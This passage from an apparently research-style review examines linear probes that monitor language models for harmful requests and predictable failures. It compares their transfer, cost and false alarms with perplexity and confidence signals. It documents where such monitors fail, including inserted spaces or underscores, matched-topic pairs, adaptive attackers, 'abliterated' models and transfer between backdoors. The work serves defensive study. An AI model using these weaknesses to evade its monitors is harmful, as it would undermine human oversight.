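| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
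| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

The lower two figures in the right-hand column come from the most demanding test, because neither the harmful nor the harmless requests came from a dataset used in fitting. They also make it unlikely that the direction responds only to alarming words, which are common in XSTest.

These results needn't contradict those of Wang and colleagues. AdvBench and Alpaca both consist largely of instructions, so Llorente-Saguer's probe had less opportunity to learn the difference between questions and instructions. Wang and colleagues also use a different measure, accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can be near zero while the AUROC is high, as in the invented example. The choice of threshold matters in Llorente-Saguer's results too. Over all the test data, where more than half of the harmful requests came from AdvBench, the difference of means had an AUROC of 0.975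 and caught 70.6% of the harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate. The optimised direction had an AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% at the same rate.

### The same topic with a different label

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, gave almost the same method a harder test. The probe again targeted harmful requests and was again fitted on 100 requests each from AdvBench and Alpaca. Schwarz used another 100 from each to choose the layer and to set the threshold so that 95% of the harmful requests scored above it. On new AdvBench requests and XSTest, the difference-of-means probe had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 in five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

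For the matched test, language models drafted pairs of requests on the same topic, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand. One request might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it after an attack. On the main set of 70 pairs, AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At the fixed thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. On XSTest, they had flagged at most 1.2% at the same thresholds.

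Within a pair, the harmful request still had the higher score 83% to 93% of the time, but one threshold may not work for every pair. If the harmful and harmless requests score 5 and 4 in one pair and 3 and 2 in another, any threshold that catches the harmful request scoring 3 also flags the harmless one scoring 4. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the others, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate was still 23% to 33%.

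Other classifiers trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca requests made the opposite error. Logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests, though they flagged at most 21% of the harmless ones.

The activations did contain the information needed to separate the matched pairs. Classifiers that Schwarz trained on some of the pairs in three of the models reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on the rest, and 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs. The original probe could fit its training data without distinguishing harmful from legitimate requests on the same topic, so it learnt an easier distinction. If the same applies to degradation, a builder should train the probe on both damaging and harmless edits of the same questions.

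Matching is hard to get right. The AUROC of a classifier that used only word frequencies fell from 0.976 to 0.535 when Schwarz moved it from the broad datasets to the pairs, so the pairs removed the old word cues. But when he trained such a classifier on the pairs, it reached 0.955, and adding the activations brought no detectable improvement, so the pairs evidently contained new word cues. An AI model that audited the pairs classified the two requests as having the same topic in 93% of cases but a similar form in only 72%. No second person checked the labels.

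Schwarz also ran a shuffling test on the partners instead of the labels, matching each harmful request with a harmless one from another pair in the same category. In four of the five models, the true pairs were in the right order significantly more often than the shuffled pairs. The scores therefore contain some information about the individual pair beyond its category, but this doesn't explain why the probes transferred badly.

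In Qwen2.5-32B, inserting spaces into the requests lowered the probe's AUROC on 151 pairs from 0.824 to 0.732, and inserting underscores lowered it to 0.721. The model could still pick out the harmful request in almost every pair. Part of the drop may come from missing text rather than poor transfer to a new perturbation, because the insertions made every request longer than the 64 tokens that the probe could read.

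### Prompts that a deployed monitor will meet

Kramár and colleagues designed their tests of the Gemini probes for cyberattack requests around such differences. They trained the probes on short prompts and conversations with several turns, including legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. They kept long prompts, existing jailbreaks and attacks from an automated adversary out of the training data. They also chose the thresholds on data that differed from the test data, to avoid tuning them to the test.

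Switching the readout from the mean to the maximum over tokens helped only with long prompts. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad transfer also requires varied training data, and that jailbreaks and long conversations remain partly unsolved. Their methods did little against attackers who adapt to the probe.

They therefore recommend having a language model judge the prompts that the probe is uncertain about, which are those scoring between a low and a high threshold. The probe decides the rest alone. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. The fallback helps with an unfamiliar prompt only if its score falls between the thresholds. Many of the prompts that Schwarz's probes wrongly flagged or missed might score outside that range, in which case the language model would not judge them.

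### Reusing weights and refitting

Llorente-Saguer's 12 models make it possible to separate reuse of the weights from reuse of the recipe. They come from four families, each with a base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and an "abliterated" version from which someone has removed the direction that makes the model refuse. Here are the results of using the base model's difference of means in the instruction-trained version, compared with refitting it there:

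| Family | Angle between directions | AUROC, reused | AUROC, refitted | TPR at 1% FPR, reused | TPR at 1% FPR, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 | 0.975 | 59.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 | 0.987 | 81.5% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.978 | 0.988 | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.922 | 0.979 | 17.5% | 75.1% |

Reusing the probe after instruction training barely reduced detections in the two Qwen families, but in Gemma-3 it lost three quarters of them. The refitted direction worked well in Gemma-3, so instruction training had moved the signal to a different direction rather than destroying it. An operator who updates a model should therefore retest the probe at the threshold in use, since an AUROC of 0.922 might look reassuring despite the lost detections.

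AUROC was at most 0.003 lower in the abliterated version than in the instruction-trained version in any family, so the probe wasn't simply detecting the model's decision to refuse. The method also worked in larger Qwen3.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters, with AUROCs between 0.98 and 0.99.

A probing method that works on average may still fail on particular data. Fomin fitted the same kind of probe separately to each model, leaving the InjecAgent dataset out of training. The probes caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks in Llama-3.1-8B and none in Qwen-3.5-2B.

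### Transfer between failures

The OpenVLA study pools wrong grasps, drops and lack of progress, so its results can't show whether a probe transfers from one kind of failure to another. A simple extension would be to fit a probe on drops and test it on wrong grasps. In the nearest evidence from language models, Mahmoud and colleagues found that a direction fitted on one backdoor was little better than chance at detecting others. There seems to be no published test of whether a probe fitted on wrong answers detects another kind of degradation.

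| Kind of transfer | Evidence and target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New perturbation | OpenVLA study: from occlusion to camera jitter; robot failure | AUROC falls from 0.972 to 0.689, with the same starting positions |
| New perturbation | Schwarz: inserted spaces or underscores; harmful requests | AUROC falls from 0.824 to 0.732 and 0.721, partly confounded by length |
| New dataset | Wang and colleagues: one malicious training dataset; malicious requests | Catches 0% to 43% of unseen attacks |
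| New dataset | Fomin: one dataset held out at a time; malicious prompts | AUROC falls from at least 0.996 to between 0.829 and 0.920 |
| New dataset | Llorente-Saguer: 100 examples per class; harmful requests | AUROC of 0.961 to 0.979 on unseen harmful datasets |
| New dataset, matched text | Schwarz: same topic, different label; harmful requests | AUROC falls from at least 0.996 to between 0.701 and 0.860 |
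| New dataset, longer prompts | Kramár and colleagues: trained on short prompts; cyberattack requests | Misses 0.4% to 99.1% of attacks, depending on the readout |
| Other model, weights reused | Llorente-Saguer: from base to instruction-trained; harmful requests | AUROC falls by at most 0.010 in three families and by 0.057 in Gemma-3 |
| Other model, probe refitted | Llorente-Saguer: 12 models; harmful requests | AUROC of 0.970 to 0.991 |
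| Other failure | Mahmoud and colleagues: from one backdoor to others; backdoored behaviour | Average AUROC of 0.47 to 0.67 |

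## Whether a probe adds to simpler warning signals

Training a probe requires labelled failures, usually new ones for each model. Simpler signals don't require them, so a probe is worth building only if it warns earlier, uses less compute or catches failures that the simpler signals miss. The main alternatives are the perplexity of the prompt (how badly the model predicts the text it receives), the model's confidence in its answer, and disagreement between its answers to several variants of the prompt.

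| Signal | Extra computation | Earliest warning |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the prompt | Almost none | Before the answer |
| Probability of the answer | None | At the first answer token if the answer is a single letter, otherwise as the model writes |
| Confidence stated in words | One short reply | Before the answer, if the system asks first |
| Disagreement between variants | One full answer per variant | After several answers |
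| Linear probe on the prompt | One weighted sum | Before the answer |

On multiple-choice questions, a probe's result is available almost no earlier than the scores of the answer letters, because the model computes those scores as soon as it has processed the prompt.

### Perplexity of the prompt

Perplexity is exp(NLL), where NLL is the negative log-likelihood averaged over the prompt's tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice between 20 equally likely tokens. A single typo barely changes the average over a long prompt. If 199 tokens each have a probability of 1/20 and a typo adds one with a probability of 1/50,000, perplexity rises from 20 to only 20.8. Over a ten-token window that includes the typo, it rises to 44.

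*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes both kinds of perplexity filter. These filters may need no extra computation if the server keeps the probabilities the model already produces. But code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so they can cause false alarms.

Perplexity filters can also miss harmful text that is fluent. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on passages that an attacker had planted among the documents a model consults. The AUROC was 0.548 on one set of questions and 0.760 on another. On a third set, a filter for high perplexity missed every planted passage.

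Typos and paraphrases would probably show the same split, because a typo often replaces a common token with rare ones, while a paraphrase can be as fluent as the original and still do harm. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's rewrites reduced performance across their datasets when the rewrites made a question more ambiguous. A perplexity threshold would therefore tend to flag even harmless typos and miss damaging paraphrases. No one seems to have published an AUROC for using perplexity to predict which typos or paraphrases do harm.

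### Predicting correctness from the question alone

To train a correctness probe, researchers run the model on questions with known answers and label each activation by whether the model answered correctly. The probe doesn't require a clean version of each prompt, even in training, because the label describes the model's answer to the prompt as given.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, fitted a difference of means at the last token of trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. One rival was a classifier that saw only the question's text, and the other was the model's own statement of its confidence, from 0 to 100%. These are the AUROCs, averaged over six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

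| Test questions | Probe | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used for fitting) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On familiar questions, the text alone predicted success slightly better than the activations did. The probe did better on new subjects, except school mathematics, where no method worked. The model's stated confidence is a weaker baseline than the probability of its answer would have been. Even so, stated confidence beat the probe in one case, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.835 for Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic.

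Longer reasoning makes it harder to predict from the question whether a model will answer correctly. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes on mathematics questions for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. From the low to the high setting, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 and that of a classifier based on word frequencies fell from 0.68 to 0.58. One possible reason is that the probe uses only activations from the prompt, and longer reasoning gives the model more chances to correct itself or go wrong afterwards.

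### Comparison with output confidence

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compared a probe with token confidence, the log-probability of the tokens the model has written so far. The model, Ouro-RLTT, runs its 48 layers four times for every token. On logic puzzles, a probe on the activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning had an AUROC of 0.758 for predicting whether the final answer would be right, versus 0.515 for token confidence.

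The test included only responses that had not yet stated an answer. An older version let the probe read up to the final answer line, but an audit of one set of puzzles found that 56% of the responses had stated the correct conclusion before that line.

On 1,164 further puzzles, most of the probe's advantage disappeared when the baseline combined token confidence with simple features of the question. This baseline did about as well as the activations, and adding the activations to it raised the AUROC by about 0.05, which could be chance. A fine-tuned language model given the same 48 tokens also matched the probe, so much of the information was available in the text.

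*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) reports better results on a narrower task. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B to add two three-digit numbers and read its activation at the equals sign, just before the answer. On a set balanced between right and wrong answers, most of their detectors predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the first digit would be right.

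Sun and colleagues compare these detectors with the 50% accuracy of guessing, but not with the probability that the model gives its chosen digit, which is available at the same token. None of the detectors was a single weighted sum. Plain linear regression failed to recover the digits, which the model arranges roughly in a circle. One successful detector used logistic classifiers to predict both the digit the model would write and the correct digit, and flagged an error when the two differed. Others used small neural networks or measured an angle.

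The balanced test also makes the detectors look more useful than they would be in practice, because the model got only 1.04% of 319,972 sums wrong. If a detector caught 95% of the errors and flagged 5% of the correct sums, only about 17% of the sums it flagged would be wrong.

### Hard questions or harmful edits

The failures in these experiments come from ordinary questions rather than from edits to them, so a probe fitted to these failures may just learn which questions are hard. Lugoloobi and colleagues used activations to predict both how difficult human students found a question and how often the model would succeed on it. Their predictions were more accurate for human difficulty (Spearman correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than for the model's success rate (0.40 to 0.64).

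A probe that only distinguishes hard questions from easy ones can appear to detect degradation. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and edits raise the failure rate from 2% to 4% on the easy ones and from 40% to 50% on the hard ones. This probe has an AUROC of 0.79 for failures among the edited questions. But it gives each question the same score before and after the edit, so its score doesn't measure the harm the edit did.

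A test on several versions of the same question would expose this. The researcher picks questions that the model answers correctly in their clean form, each with one edit that makes the answer wrong and one that doesn't. The probe scores each version separately. What matters is how often the damaging edit gets the higher score, with ties counting as half:

| What the probe detects | Damaging edit above clean version | Damaging edit above harmless edit |
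|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 50% | 50% |
| Any edit | 100% | 50% |
| Degradation | Well above 50% | Well above 50% |

A test of the probe should use questions and types of edit that are absent from its training data. The same test should be run on perplexity and the probability of the answer, since the probe adds nothing if they detect degraded outputs equally well.

Hu and colleagues compared damaging edits with harmless ones in this way, but computing their scores requires the clean question. Kirin compared right and wrong responses to the same unedited puzzle. The probe gave the right response the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, so it detected something besides the puzzle's difficulty. But it had also read the first 48 tokens of each response, and a probe that reads only the prompt would have given both responses the same score. Neither Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues nor Lugoloobi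 and colleagues tested their question-only probes on clean and edited versions of a question.

### Disagreement between variants

A system can measure disagreement without knowing the clean question by making variants of the prompt it receives, but typos and paraphrases may change the task. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, study retokenization, which leaves the text unchanged but splits tokens such as "probable" into shorter ones from the same vocabulary, such as "prob" and "able".

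They measured the displacement at the last prompt token in OLMo-2-7B, an open model with published training checkpoints. As training progressed, the average displacement shrank for both retokenized and misspelt prompts at every layer they plotted except the last, where it grew. That last layer only rescales the output of the layer before it, so the growth there may be largely due to rescaling.

The internal differences still affected the output. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks with automatic tests, Jain and colleagues counted how often at least one of several attempts passed. Repeated random sampling from the original prompt did best, misspelt prompts came second and retokenized prompts last. The order was the same when all three were allowed the same total number of prompt tokens. Retokenized prompts used the most tokens because retokenizing splits words into more pieces.

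This experiment measures whether variants help to find a correct program, not whether disagreement between them predicts an error. It does suggest that retokenization would be a poor source of variants for a warning system, since it often causes the model to fail tasks it would otherwise get right. A majority vote would not always find the right answer either, since only 20 of 1,280 retokenized prompts led to a passing program on five tasks that the researchers examined more closely.

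Agreement between repeated answers to the same prompt is a stronger alternative to probes. Once several responses to a puzzle were complete, adding Kirin's early probe to their agreement did not measurably improve decisions about when to withhold an answer. That result may not extend to other tasks. For example, disagreement between OpenVLA's proposed actions predicted robot failures no better than chance.

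### What an alarm costs

The main argument for a probe is that a system can't afford several answers to every prompt. Whether the probe saves money depends on its false alarms. Take 10,000 edited prompts and the 2.48% failure rate that Hu and colleagues observed on ReClor, which gives 248 failures. A detector that catches 80% of them at a 5% false positive rate raises

0.80 × 248 = 198 true alarms

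0.05 × 9,752 = 488 false alarms

so 198 of 686 alarms, or 29%, are justified. If it could catch 80% at a 1% false positive rate, there would be only 98 false alarms, and 67% of alarms would be justified.

Changing the first detector's threshold would not make it perform as well as the second. If the scores of failures and successes are Gaussian with equal spread, the first has an AUROC of 0.96 and would catch only 56% of failures at a 1% false positive rate. Catching 80% at that rate takes an AUROC of 0.99. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.78, the average for Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe on trivia, would catch 29% of failures at a 5% false positive rate, giving 72 true alarms and the same 488 false ones.

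Even the 80% detector at a 5% false positive rate could save a lot of computation. Generating four extra answers only for flagged prompts takes 2,744 answers, while generating them for every prompt takes 40,000. But the 50 failures that the probe misses would get no second check.

### Responses to an alarm

Asking the model to redo flagged steps helped only a little in the one experiment here that measured it. Sun and colleagues applied their detector to 685 addition steps from school mathematics problems, in a sample with far more errors than usual. It flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. The system then told the model that each flagged step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the calculation. This corrected 11.8% of the flagged errors and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. At that rate, the 198 true alarms in the example would lead to about 23 corrections from 686 repeated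 requests.

A system can also send flagged questions to a stronger model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used predicted success to choose between models, and matched the accuracy of the best single model on a mathematics benchmark at up to 70% lower cost. A probe that only detects hard questions is enough for this, because a stronger model can help whether or not an edit made the question hard. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) uses a probe's prediction to decide when a model should ask a question before it continues.

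Withholding flagged answers prevents some errors but also withholds some good answers. Kirin's probe raised accuracy on the remaining answers by 4.2 percentage points when the system withheld 30% of all answers. In the example with 686 alarms, withholding every flagged answer would lower the failure rate among the answers users see from 2.48% to 0.53%, but it would also withhold 488 good answers.

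Normalising the text, for instance with a spelling corrector, would help only if the edit caused the problem. Perçin and colleagues point out that a corrector takes extra computation and may misread specialist terms such as "agentic", which existing spell-checkers often flag as an error. Supplying relevant documents may work better for factual questions. In their experiments, models mostly recovered from typos in 10% of the words when given documents containing the answer. But a real system has to find those documents first, and typos also made the searches less accurate.
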